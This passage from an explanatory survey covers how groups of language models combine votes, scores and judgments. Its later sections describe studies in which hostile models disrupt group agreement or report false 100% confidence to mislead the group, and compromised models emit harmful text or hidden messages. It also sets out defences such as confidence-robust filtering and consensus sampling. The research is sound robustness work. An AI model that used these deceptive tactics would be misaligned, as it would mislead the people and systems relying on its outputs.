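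Li and Hai couldn't calculate a correlation for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, and they had to adjust their estimates for about three-quarters of the committees because the estimates contradicted each other. They also didn't separate shared bias from difficulty, and models can miss the same bug just because it is subtle. After allowing for how capable the models were, they found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs.

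Eight of the 28 were commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On items they should have rejected, $\rho$ averaged 0.90 for factual claims and 0.78 for misconceptions. These averages come from only three and ten pairs of models, because most of the others erred too rarely or too uniformly to compare. They don't suggest that stronger models make more varied mistakes, which fits what Kim and colleagues found.

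It isn't clear whether models share fewer errors when they reason step by step before voting. Reasoning made no detectable difference for the eight commercial models. Among eleven downloadable models, it seemed to lower the correlation between their errors, most reliably on factual claims and misconceptions. But in Kohli's experiment, reasoning raised $r$ from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

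### Choosing the approval threshold by cost

Correlation also affects how many approvals a group should require. Suppose nine reviewers each have an accuracy of 0.8, and good and bad changes are equally common. The table gives the odds that a change is good after a given number of approvals.

| Approvals out of nine | Odds if errors are independent | Odds if $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
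| 6 | 64 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 7 | 1,024 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 16,384 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 9 | 262,144 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

Suppose merging a bad change is three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, so the group should merge a change only if the odds that it is good exceed three to one. A simple majority of five approvals is enough if the voters' errors are independent, but the group should require seven if the errors are correlated.

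To find the best threshold in general, Li and Hai let $\kappa$ be the cost of accepting every bad case divided by the cost of rejecting every good one. The loss is then the share of good cases that the group rejects, plus $\kappa$ times the share of bad cases that it accepts. Raising the threshold from $k$ to $k+1$ approvals affects only the cases with exactly $k$. It pays if

$$\kappa \cdot P(k \text{ approvals} \mid \text{bad}) > P(k \text{ approvals} \mid \text{good}).$$

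A group with enough past cases can estimate both probabilities by counting, without a formula for the correlation.

Li and Hai chose thresholds using half of their items and tested them on the other half, with values of $\kappa$ from 1/4 to 4. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. More than four-fifths of the total 15.7% improvement came from considering costs, so a group that knows its costs but not its correlations can get most of the benefit. For committees made up of repeated votes by one model, the improvement was only about 2%, because the votes nearly always agree and the threshold rarely matters.

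Rules at the two extremes lose the most protection when errors are correlated. A group that requires unanimity relies on at least one member noticing each bad case, and shared errors make it more likely that nobody does. The same applies to good cases when one approval is enough. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the employers had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview at all, but in the simulation about 20% had none. (Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, and a perfect set of employers would have rejected them too.)

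Li and Hai also found that unanimous approval can be a bad sign. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, nine approvals out of nine may be weaker evidence than eight, because unanimity is typical of the cases that mislead all the voters together.

### When several votes from one model are enough

Li and Hai gained almost nothing from repeated votes by one model, but such votes were essential to a system that took more than a million steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move ruins it. A model that errs once in a thousand moves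 therefore has practically no chance of finishing.

For each move, Meyerson and colleagues sent a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a fresh request with the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle. They kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the votes are independent, each is right with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong alternative, then a lead of $k$ votes picks the right answer with probability

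$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, this is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1%. With a lead of two, that chance would have been about 65%.

The calculation assumes independence, so Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found that it got no move wrong both times. This rules out a strong correlation between the errors in the two runs, but not a weak one. At one error in a thousand moves, a correlation of $r = 0.4$ would have produced about four shared errors, while $r = 0.1$ would have produced one on average, and often none.

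In the full run, the model was wrong twice in a row on more moves than would be expected if its errors were independent, mainly when its answers were very long or badly formatted. Answers of more than about 700 *tokens* (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly one time in ten. The system discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again, which removed many of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

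The two results are consistent once we distinguish accuracy on a single question from average accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of being right on every question, so its errors are random, and taking the majority of three votes raises its accuracy to 97.2%. The second is always right on nine-tenths of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so its accuracy stays at 90% however often it votes. With unlimited votes, a model gets a question right if the correct answer is the one it gives most often.

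That was the case for every move in the puzzle. The moves were all alike, and the model had a correct strategy to follow, so nearly all its errors were slips. Li and Hai's models had to spot a bug or reject a popular misconception, and when they failed, they usually failed every time. They also answered with a single word, which left little room for variation. When five of the models reasoned before judging factual claims, $\rho$ between repeated votes by the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Meyerson and colleagues set the randomness in the choice of words lower than Li and Hai did, so it doesn't explain the contrast.

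Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on breaking a task into steps small enough that the right answer is the most likely one. They gave the models a strategy, and they leave tasks where models must also find one to future work. For steps with persistently high error rates, they suggest rewording the request between votes.

Other designs assume that agents err independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from a company that sells AI agents, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if five agents each err 5% of the time, their majority errs only 0.11% of the time. They justify assuming independence by giving each agent a different random seed, the number that determines its random choices, and they also discuss the effect of correlation. If their agents' errors had a $\rho$ of 0.6, the majority would be wrong 1.7% of the time even with an unlimited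 number of agents, about 15 times the rate they calculate for five.

Before relying on the assumption, a developer can check it by asking the model each question in a labelled sample ten or twenty times. The share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct estimates the highest accuracy that voting can reach with that model, however many times it votes.

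## Experiments: one deciding model against a vote

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work on a task together, and found that a single decider was the most common way to settle on a result. One model, usually chosen in advance and called a leader, judge, critic or planner, among other names, made the final decision. Plurality voting was the main alternative. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) similarly found that most systems use a majority vote, a judge, or discussion until nobody disagrees.

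Most such systems answer questions that have a correct answer, so Tillmann goes too far in also concluding from Arrow's theorem that no optimal decision process exists for them. If models err independently and the group knows their accuracies, a weighted vote is right at least as often as any other rule. Real models share errors and nobody knows their exact accuracies, so developers have to test which method works better.

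### Ten copies of one model

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on three multiple-choice exams. MMLU covers 57 subjects and has four options per question, MMLU-Pro is harder and has up to ten, and ARC-Challenge covers science. For each question, ten copies of a model ranked the options, and a voting rule combined the rankings. The informed decider was an eleventh copy that read the ten rankings before answering, so it took slightly more computation than a vote. The random ballot was the baseline because its accuracy equals that of an average copy.

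| Model and exam | Random ballot | Informed decider | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3-70b, MMLU-Pro | 43.2% | 44.6% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8b, ARC-Challenge | 66.2% | 52.8% | 71.3% |

Plurality beat the informed decider in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and exam. The decider won the other six by less than two points each, and its worst loss was by 18.5 points, with Llama-3-8b on ARC-Challenge.

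Plurality usually gained little over the random ballot, though. In 14 of the 24 combinations it gained less than one point, in eight it gained one point or more, and in the other two it did slightly worse. One would expect this if copies of a model mostly repeat each other's mistakes.

GPT-4's gain of 6.9 points on MMLU is the largest in the experiment, but part of it may come from a weak baseline. A single GPT-4 did much better when it scored the options than when it ranked them, and ten copies that gave scores reached 80.7%. Switching from rankings to scores could therefore have produced most of the improvement.

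The choice of voting rule mattered less. On MMLU, six rules that used GPT-4's rankings all scored between 81.9% and 82.5%. The rules differed more when Zhao and colleagues checked whether the right answer was among the group's top two or three. Plurality did relatively badly because it ignores everything below first place. A group that wants to rule out the worst options would therefore do better with the Borda count or ranked pairs.

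Most of the benefit appeared with only three voters. Adding a second voter didn't help, because two voters who disagree produce a tie. The GPT models did noticeably worse in pairs than alone.

A decider that relied on its own judgment would have lost nothing when it received random rankings instead of real ones. GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.1% to 70.9%, and Qwen-2-72b's on ARC-Challenge fell from 86.0% to 36.7%, although an average copy of Qwen-2-72b was right 85.8% of the time. (A vote on random rankings would have done worse still, with an accuracy of about 25%.)

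### Random faults and coordinated faults

When Zhao and colleagues replaced working copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with voters that answered at random, the informed decider's accuracy collapsed first. Most voting rules largely kept their accuracy until about four of the ten voters were faulty, then fell towards the 25% expected from guessing. Plurality was as robust as more complicated rules.

Random voting is a mild fault because random voters rarely agree with each other. With four options, a random voter picks the right answer a quarter of the time and spreads its other votes over the three wrong ones. The table shows how often plurality would choose the right answer if every working voter chose it and ties were broken at random.

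| Faulty voters out of ten | Faulty voters answer at random | Faulty voters all choose the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 6 | 96.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 83.7% | 0% |

The real groups declined sooner than the middle column suggests, presumably because the working copies didn't always agree. If six working voters split four to two in favour of the right answer, four random voters leave it with about a 91% chance of winning, but four coordinated voters can join the two mistaken ones and defeat it every time. The experiment therefore shows how well a vote works when some models are broken, but a group that expects hostile models should rely on the worst-case bound of $2f+1$ voters for $f$ faults.

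### A decider that reads the reasons

The informed decider in these tests saw only rankings, which a voting rule can count without help. A decider might be more useful if it could read the other models' arguments. In *AgentCDM* (2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues had five copies of a model answer each question with a supporting analysis, and a decider read all five responses before giving the final answer. The team used the same three exams and tested five base models.

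This time the informed decider beat plurality in eight of 15 combinations and lost in seven. It lost all six times with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which had the lowest individual scores on every exam, and won eight of nine times with GLM-4-9B, Qwen-2-72B and GPT-4. This suggests that reading arguments helps only models that can judge them.

| Model and exam | One copy | Plurality | Informed decider | Trained decider |
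|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.4% | 59.9% | 50.9% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-2-72B, MMLU | 68.7% | 68.6% | 72.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4, MMLU | 84.7% | 84.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.5% | 32.0% | 31.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | 69.0% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

Plurality voting scored within two points of a single copy in all 15 cases here, and GPT-4's large gain on MMLU disappeared. A single GPT-4 scored 84.7% on MMLU, compared with 75.6% in the earlier test, which again suggests that the earlier gain was due in large part to a weak baseline.

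The last column shows a decider that the team trained for the job from a model with about seven billion parameters. The training followed a method for intelligence analysts called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The decider lists the possible answers, marks each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each answer, and provisionally chooses the answer with the least evidence against it. Then it looks for weaknesses in that choice. At first the decider earned rewards for correct answers and for following these steps closely. Later, the instructions became shorter and the rewards allowed more freedom.

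The trained decider beat both plurality and the untrained decider in 13 of the 15 cases. In the other two, both with GPT-4, it trailed the untrained decider by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Training therefore made a small model about as good at judging GPT-4's answers as GPT-4 itself.

It's less clear how much the advisers contributed. On MMLU-Pro, a single Mistral-7B was right 32.5% of the time, while the trained decider reached 61.8% with five Mistral-7B advisers. The decider can't have got most of that accuracy from their answers, so it must often have worked out the answer itself. A fair test of the group would compare it with the trained decider answering alone. The training questions also mattered. A decider trained on ARC-Challenge scored 52.0% on MMLU-Pro, while one trained on MMLU-Pro itself scored 65.2%.

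The same step-by-step instructions had mixed effects on models without the training. They raised Qwen-2-72B's accuracy as a decider on MMLU from 72.1% to 76.2%, but lowered GPT-4's on MMLU-Pro from 71.2% to 64.2%. Adding advisers helped GPT-4 but hurt Mistral-7B. The team acknowledges that it assumed cooperative advisers, so these results don't show how the decider would handle an adviser that argues persuasively for a wrong answer.

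### Does discussion help?

A group of models can discuss a question and then all vote, instead of letting one model decide. In a typical *multi-agent debate*, each model answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. They gave seven tests to groups of five copies of a model and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after debate.

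| Average over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best debate through a central model | 66.7% | 60.9% |

In the last row, a central model read the others' answers and produced a new one in each round, much like an informed decider. This setup did worse on average than a single copy, mostly because it did badly at arithmetic. The central version of Qwen2.5-7B got 43% to 55% of the arithmetic questions right, compared with 81% for one copy and 99% for a vote.

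Arithmetic also explains much of the advantage of voting over debate. When the two mathematical tests are excluded, Qwen2.5-7B averages 70.3% with two rounds of open debate and 69.1% with a vote. Llama3.1-8B still does better with a vote, but the vote's lead over open debate falls to about one point. The results therefore support voting more clearly for calculations, where mistakes are often random slips, than for the other questions.

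Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a model in which each agent treats the others' answers as votes. Each agent can be pictured as having an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. It answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. For each answer it reads from the others, it adds one ball of the matching colour. If 60% of the balls in every urn are the colour of the correct answer, then on average 60% of the added balls are too, so the expected share stays at 60%. This makes the share a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

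Debate can still make the final vote worse in this model, because it makes the agents more alike. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they debate until they all agree and their average accuracy doesn't change, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The urn model leaves out the main reason for debate, which is that a good argument may convince someone who would reject a bad one. An agent that can recognise a correct proof should add more balls for it than for a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues improved debate by changing the procedure so that correct answers had more influence than wrong ones. Ordinary debate apparently didn't favour correct answers enough by itself among the copies they tested.

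In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared ways of ending a discussion among three copies of Llama 3 8B, which played experts in different fields. Under the consensus rules, the copies revised a shared answer until enough of them agreed with it. Under the voting rules, they proposed separate answers and then voted. On average, voting scored 13.2 points higher on three reasoning tests, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three knowledge tests.

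The first average combines very different results. Voting led by 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. On the murder mysteries, consensus scored 28.4%, about the same as a single model that reasoned step by step, so the discussion seems to have added nothing there. The differences on the knowledge tests, from 1.3 to 4.9 points, are close in size to the variation between runs.

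Agents also talked for longer under the voting rules, which didn't allow a vote until the third round and took 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 1.4 for the consensus rules. The extra discussion probably didn't cause voting's advantage, because in a separate test, more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. Adding agents slightly improved accuracy. Requiring every agent to write its own answer before any discussion improved results by up to 3.3 points, which fits the idea that a group benefits when its members form their opinions separately.

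Approval voting often failed to produce a decision. Each agent could vote for as many answers as it liked, and the agents often approved all of them. The group had no winner in 59% of cases, and Kaesberg and colleagues left this rule out of their averages.

Unanimity can cause a different kind of deadlock. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), three agents divided three goods among themselves, and each mainly wanted a different one. Any division stayed in force until enough agents voted for another. Unanimity kept the existing division in 93% of rounds. After ten rounds, it had produced about 48% of the greatest possible total benefit, compared with about 80% under the best rule. But it also gave the most equal results. The worst-off agent had 88% as much benefit as the best-off one, compared with 58% under plurality. The agents had differing preferences and there was no correct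 answer to find, so a group might reasonably accept a lower total for a more equal division.

### Can models agree when some are hostile?

The discussions described so far involved only cooperative models. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave models a simple task, then added some meant to disrupt it. Each honest model started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of these starting numbers. There was no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every model sent a number and a short justification to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, and counted as a failure if that hadn't happened within 50 rounds.

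Even without hostile models, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Telling the larger model that some members might be hostile, when none were, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

An ordinary program could solve this version of the task in one round by having every member adopt the lowest number it receives. The models had to find such a rule for themselves and all follow the same one. Their difficulty is therefore with coordination, and is weak evidence about whether they could vote on a question if a separate program counted the ballots.

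Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile models to a group of eight honest ones. A single hostile model made the success rate collapse. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. The hostile models had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't use a traitor's most damaging tactic in the generals' problem. The generals' method would guarantee agreement among nine members with one traitor even without that restriction.

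A result from the previous year seems to point the other way. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven models could reach the right answer with six faulty members. Under the classical bound, a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, so seven members can tolerate only two.

The six faulty members, however, were weaker models that didn't try to mislead anyone. In some tests, GPT-4o-mini was the honest member and copies of GPT-3.5-turbo were the faulty ones. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models usually got them right and weak ones often didn't. In a first experiment, with all seven members connected to each other, 63% of the individual answers to the maths questions were right before any discussion. If the six faulty members had always been wrong, at most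 one in seven answers (14%) could have been right, so most of the faulty members' answers must have been correct.

In the most successful version, all six weaker models started with wrong answers, yet the group reached the right one every time. It used a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues had trained the probes on examples of right and wrong answers. Each member could adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour had a higher estimate. The group then chose the answer with the highest average estimate, so the probe in effect selected the one member to follow.

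In another version, the models reported their own confidence. The group's accuracy was still 90% to 100% on the maths questions, but only 20% to 40% on a test of whether models can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. On that test, the reported confidence apparently did not reliably indicate which models were right.

A hostile member could exploit the method that uses self-reported confidence by claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with groups of four strong models, two weak ones and one that sent wrong answers with a reported confidence of 100%. On 100 maths problems, the group's majority was right 35% to 43% of the time, depending on which members could talk to each other. The strong models had been right about 80% of the time before the discussion, so the group would have done better to follow any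 one of them.

Lee and colleagues proposed a method in which each member scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers, discards up to a fixed number of neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the majority was right on 79% to 80% of the same problems.

| | Task | Faulty members | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
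| Berdoz and colleagues | Agree on any starting number | Try to prevent agreement | All honest members hold the same valid number in time | One hostile member ruins most runs |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answer ten selected questions | Weaker models that don't lie | The group's answer is right | Up to 100% with six of seven faulty |
| Lee and colleagues | Answer 100 maths problems | One liar and two weaker models | The group's majority is right | 35–43% with self-reported confidence, 79–80% when members judge for themselves |

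These results are compatible because the groups faced different problems. Models answering the same maths question can work towards the same answer without coordinating, because the question determines which answer is correct, whereas nothing in the number game determines which number to choose. A weak model that makes a mistake also does less harm than one that acts to prevent agreement.

For the same reasons, success with six of seven faulty members doesn't refute the classical bound. The bound is about what a group can guarantee when faulty members may do anything, including lie about their confidence. It also assumes that members can judge an answer only by each other's messages. If they can check it independently, one working member may be enough. Suppose seven models try to find two factors of a large number, and only one succeeds. The others can confirm its answer by multiplying the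 factors, however many wrong answers they have received. The trained probe played a similar role, but it could make mistakes. It would also need access to the true internal activity of every member, including the hostile ones.

Lee and colleagues also tested a current model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four copies of it and three hostile members worked on problems from a mathematics competition, and all four copies were right on every problem before the discussion. After the discussion, the majority was right on 10% of the problems with self-reported confidence, and on 93% when members judged the messages for themselves. A plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, because the four copies were already a majority of the seven. It would also have needed only seven model calls per problem, compared with 91 for six rounds of judging and revising.

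Discussion could still help when the strong members are not a majority, or when they disagree. The smaller models in Lee and colleagues' experiments often improved when they judged each other's answers. But the method depends on that judgment, and an overconfident weak model may discard the answers that would have corrected it. The hostile members used only one tactic, so a more persuasive liar might do more damage.

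### Abstaining when models disagree

A vote counts matching answers, but if several models each write a paragraph, no two will be identical. A reader can't be relied on to remove harmful paragraphs either, since some harmful content, such as a hidden message, may look innocent. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for this case that uses a language model's ability to calculate how likely it would have been to write any given text.

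Suppose there are $k$ models, and the group hopes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure picks a model at random and has it write an answer $y$. Every model then calculates its own probability of writing $y$. The group accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}.$$

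If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after $R$ failed attempts it abstains.

The denominator is the probability of drawing $y$, so it cancels out, and in each attempt the group produces $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it. That can't be higher than the average for the $s$ safest models. Adding this up over all harmful answers shows that the probability of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

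Suppose two of three models give a harmful answer 1% of the time and the third, compromised model gives it 90% of the time. Otherwise, all three give the same harmless answer. A random ballot among the models would be harmful about 31% of the time. With $s = 2$, each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the harmful answer and a 54.5% chance of producing the harmless one. The drawback of the guarantee is that the other 44.5% of attempts produce no answer.

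| Attempts allowed | Group abstains | Answer is harmful | Guaranteed limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5% |

A smaller $s$ makes the group more cautious. If $s$ equals $k$, the group accepts every answer and the method is the random ballot. If $s$ is 1, every model can in effect veto an answer by giving it a very low probability. This makes the group as safe as its safest member, but a single faulty model can force it to abstain almost every time.

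The method doesn't need a majority of safe models, even if the compromised ones coordinate. But the guarantee is only as good as the $s$ safest models, and it gives no protection if they all share the same harmful tendency. Safe models must also be reasonably likely to write the same text. This is much harder for a page than for a single word, because two models that agree completely may still word their answers differently, and the group will then usually abstain.

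## Limits on combining model scores, labels and linked claims

Consensus sampling uses the probabilities that models give to a text, and simpler systems combine such numbers too. A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into labelled classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits. It usually gives every label a score between 0 and 1. Developers often average the scores of several classifiers and choose the label with the highest average. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't directly cover this method, but *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (Kedziora, 2024) proves a version that does.

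An *ensemble* is a group of models together with a rule for combining their scores. Suppose there are at least three labels and each model is able to put them in any order. No ensemble can then meet all four of these conditions:

- *No controlling model.* There is no model whose order of two labels always settles the choice between them.
- *Unanimity.* If every model scores one label above another, the ensemble chooses it over the other.
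- *Choice reversal.* The ensemble reverses its choice between two labels only if at least one model has reversed its order of them.
- *Deletion.* Removing labels that the ensemble didn't choose leaves its choice the same.

The proof identifies a dictator the same way Geanakoplos's does. The deletion condition is equivalent to transitivity, and choice reversal replaces independence. So an ensemble that no single model controls must sometimes ignore unanimous agreement, change its choice when no model has changed its order, or depend on labels it would never choose. The last of these happened in the nine reviewers' plurality vote, where A won but would have lost to B without C, which came last.

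The average of several models' scores can change even when each model's ranking stays the same. Kedziora's example uses three decision trees, which classify things by working through a series of yes-or-no questions.

| Case and label | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, label 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
| First case, label 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3967 |
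| First case, label 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2033 |
| Second case, label 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
| Second case, label 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.4033 |
| Second case, label 3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.1967 |

Only tree 1's scores change in the second case, and their order is still label 1, label 2, label 3. But the small shift towards label 2 makes label 2 the winner. Two of the three trees score label 1 highest in both cases, so a majority vote would have chosen label 1 both times.

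### Whether the reversal is a defect

Kedziora regards such reversals as instability. Two nearly identical cases can get different labels, and a minor update to one model can change a prediction, which makes the ensemble hard to explain to its users.

The choice reversal condition, however, prevents an ensemble from using anything except the order in which each model ranks the options. Suppose three models put the probability that a software change is safe at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.47, so the ensemble rejects the change. If the first model then runs a successful test and raises its figure to 0.9, the average rises to 0.57 and the ensemble approves the change. This violates the condition, because the decision reversed although no model changed its ranking of approval and rejection. But it would be odd to call the reversal a defect, since it reflects new evidence from the test.

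A more suitable condition for scores is that the choice between two labels should depend only on the scores of those two. Averages meet this condition and the other three, much as median grading meets Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. But averages meet the deletion condition only if the remaining scores stay fixed when a label is removed, and probabilities usually change. If someone removes label 3 from the second case and each tree rescales its other two scores to add up to 1, label 1 averages 0.501 and label 2 averages 0.499, so the choice goes back to label 1.

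Any method that picks the highest number will have close cases, but a developer can find them. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top label can't change if its lead is more than twice the largest change in any model's scores. In Kedziora's first case, the lead was only 0.0033.

Kedziora also proved that the instability disappears if every model ranks the labels in the true order once it has enough training data. Averaging then meets all the conditions because the models agree, but there is little to gain from combining models that always agree.

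### Confident models and comparable scores

A more practical worry about averages is that one model with extreme scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose four of five models give a change a 60% chance of being safe and the fifth gives it 5%. The average is 49%, so the group rejects a change that a majority vote would have approved by four to one. Rejecting it is right if the fifth model has found a serious bug, but not if that model routinely gives extreme scores.

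When a panel of five models averages its scores, a model that always answers 0 or 1 determines every decision if the other four always answer between 0.4 and 0.6. That model is a dictator in practice, although the formula gives all five equal weight. Using the median would prevent this, but it would also ignore a model that was the only one to find a bug.

Averages therefore make sense only if a score of 0.9 means roughly the same thing from every model. *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) proves an impossibility theorem for the case where scores aren't comparable. It considers learning from several sources of data, such as hospitals that each measure a candidate program's error on their own patients. The learning method must prefer a program that does better at every hospital, compare programs only by how each hospital ranks them, and give the same result if a hospital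 changes the units or zero point of its figures. With three or more hospitals, the only method that meets these conditions is to minimise the error at one of them.

Muandet concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of a common scale. Adding one wouldn't be enough, because the second requirement allows the method to use only rankings. The hospitals would also have to give up that requirement, and then they could average their error rates.

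Combining scores can improve accuracy enough to justify the extra work. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small language models on 1,560 questions. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their top answers raised accuracy by 8.4 points, and weighting the models by reliability added another 5.5. Averaging may help partly because it can choose an answer that no model puts first. If one model gives A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, B wins with an average of 0.45, against 0.275 for both A and C.

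The weighted group was right 76.9% of the time, which implies about 63% for the plain vote and 71% for the unweighted average. The best single model scored 75.0%, so the group beat it only when weighted, and then by only about two points.

Rozza and colleagues estimated the weights without an answer key. They started with a guess at each model's reliability and used it to estimate the right answers. They then reset each reliability estimate to the average probability the model had given to those answers, and repeated both steps until the figures settled. As with other methods based on agreement, this can make models that share the same mistakes look more reliable than they are.

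Weighting the models' scores doesn't avoid Kedziora's theorem. If all the weights are positive, the average still violates choice reversal. If one is negative, the combined scores can favor a different label from the one every model scores highest. Suppose one model scores two labels 0.51 and 0.49, another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and the models' weights are 1 and −0.5. The weighted totals are 0.06 for the first label and 0.44 for the second, so the second is chosen even though both models score the first higher. This violates unanimity, but it is reasonable if the second model is usually wrong, because its confidence in a label is then evidence against that label.

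### Voting on the steps of a proof

Some questions depend on each other. Suppose three models check a proof with two steps, which is valid only if both steps are sound.

| | Step 1 sound? | Step 2 sound? | Proof valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts both steps and rejects the proof, a result called the *doctrinal paradox*. If each model independently accepts each step with probability one half, the paradox occurs 9.4% of the time. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) credits List and Pettit with generalizing the paradox into an impossibility theorem, which founded the study of how groups combine logically connected judgments.

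*Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) shows that in this kind of case, a group that decides the two steps and the conclusion separately, respects unanimity and never contradicts itself must be an oligarchy, which here accepts a claim exactly when all the oligarchs do. If all three models are oligarchs, the group rejects both steps and the proof. This is consistent, but it lets one faulty model block every proof. Tolerating a few contradictions doesn't help much, because rules that rarely produce contradictions are close to rules that never do, however many voters there are.

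Letting the group leave some claims undecided doesn't help either. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) lists several results in which a group that may abstain but must stay consistent is again an oligarchy.

The usual solution is to vote either on the steps, and work out the verdict from the results, or on the verdict alone. The table compares the two methods for three models that each judge a step correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors.

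| | Group right if it votes on the steps | Group right if it votes on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps sound | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One step flawed | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Both steps flawed | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the steps recognises valid proofs more often than voting on the verdict, but catches slightly fewer flawed ones. In larger groups, voting on the verdict can reject a valid proof more often than not. If each model is right about a step 70% of the time, it accepts a valid two-step proof with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so a majority of 101 models would accept it only about 42% of the time. If the models voted on the steps, they would almost always accept it.

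Voting on the steps can also mislead. Suppose half of all steps are sound, and each model is right about a step 80% of the time. A step accepted by two votes to one then has a 0.8 probability of being sound. In the paradox above, the proof has a 0.64 probability of being valid, so the group should accept it although two of the three models wouldn't. But if a proof has four steps, each accepted by two votes to one, its probability of being valid is only 0.41, and the group would still accept it by voting on the steps. The best method here is to estimate the probability that each step is sound, multiply the results, and compare the product with the threshold for accepting a proof.

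### Sorting items so that no class is empty

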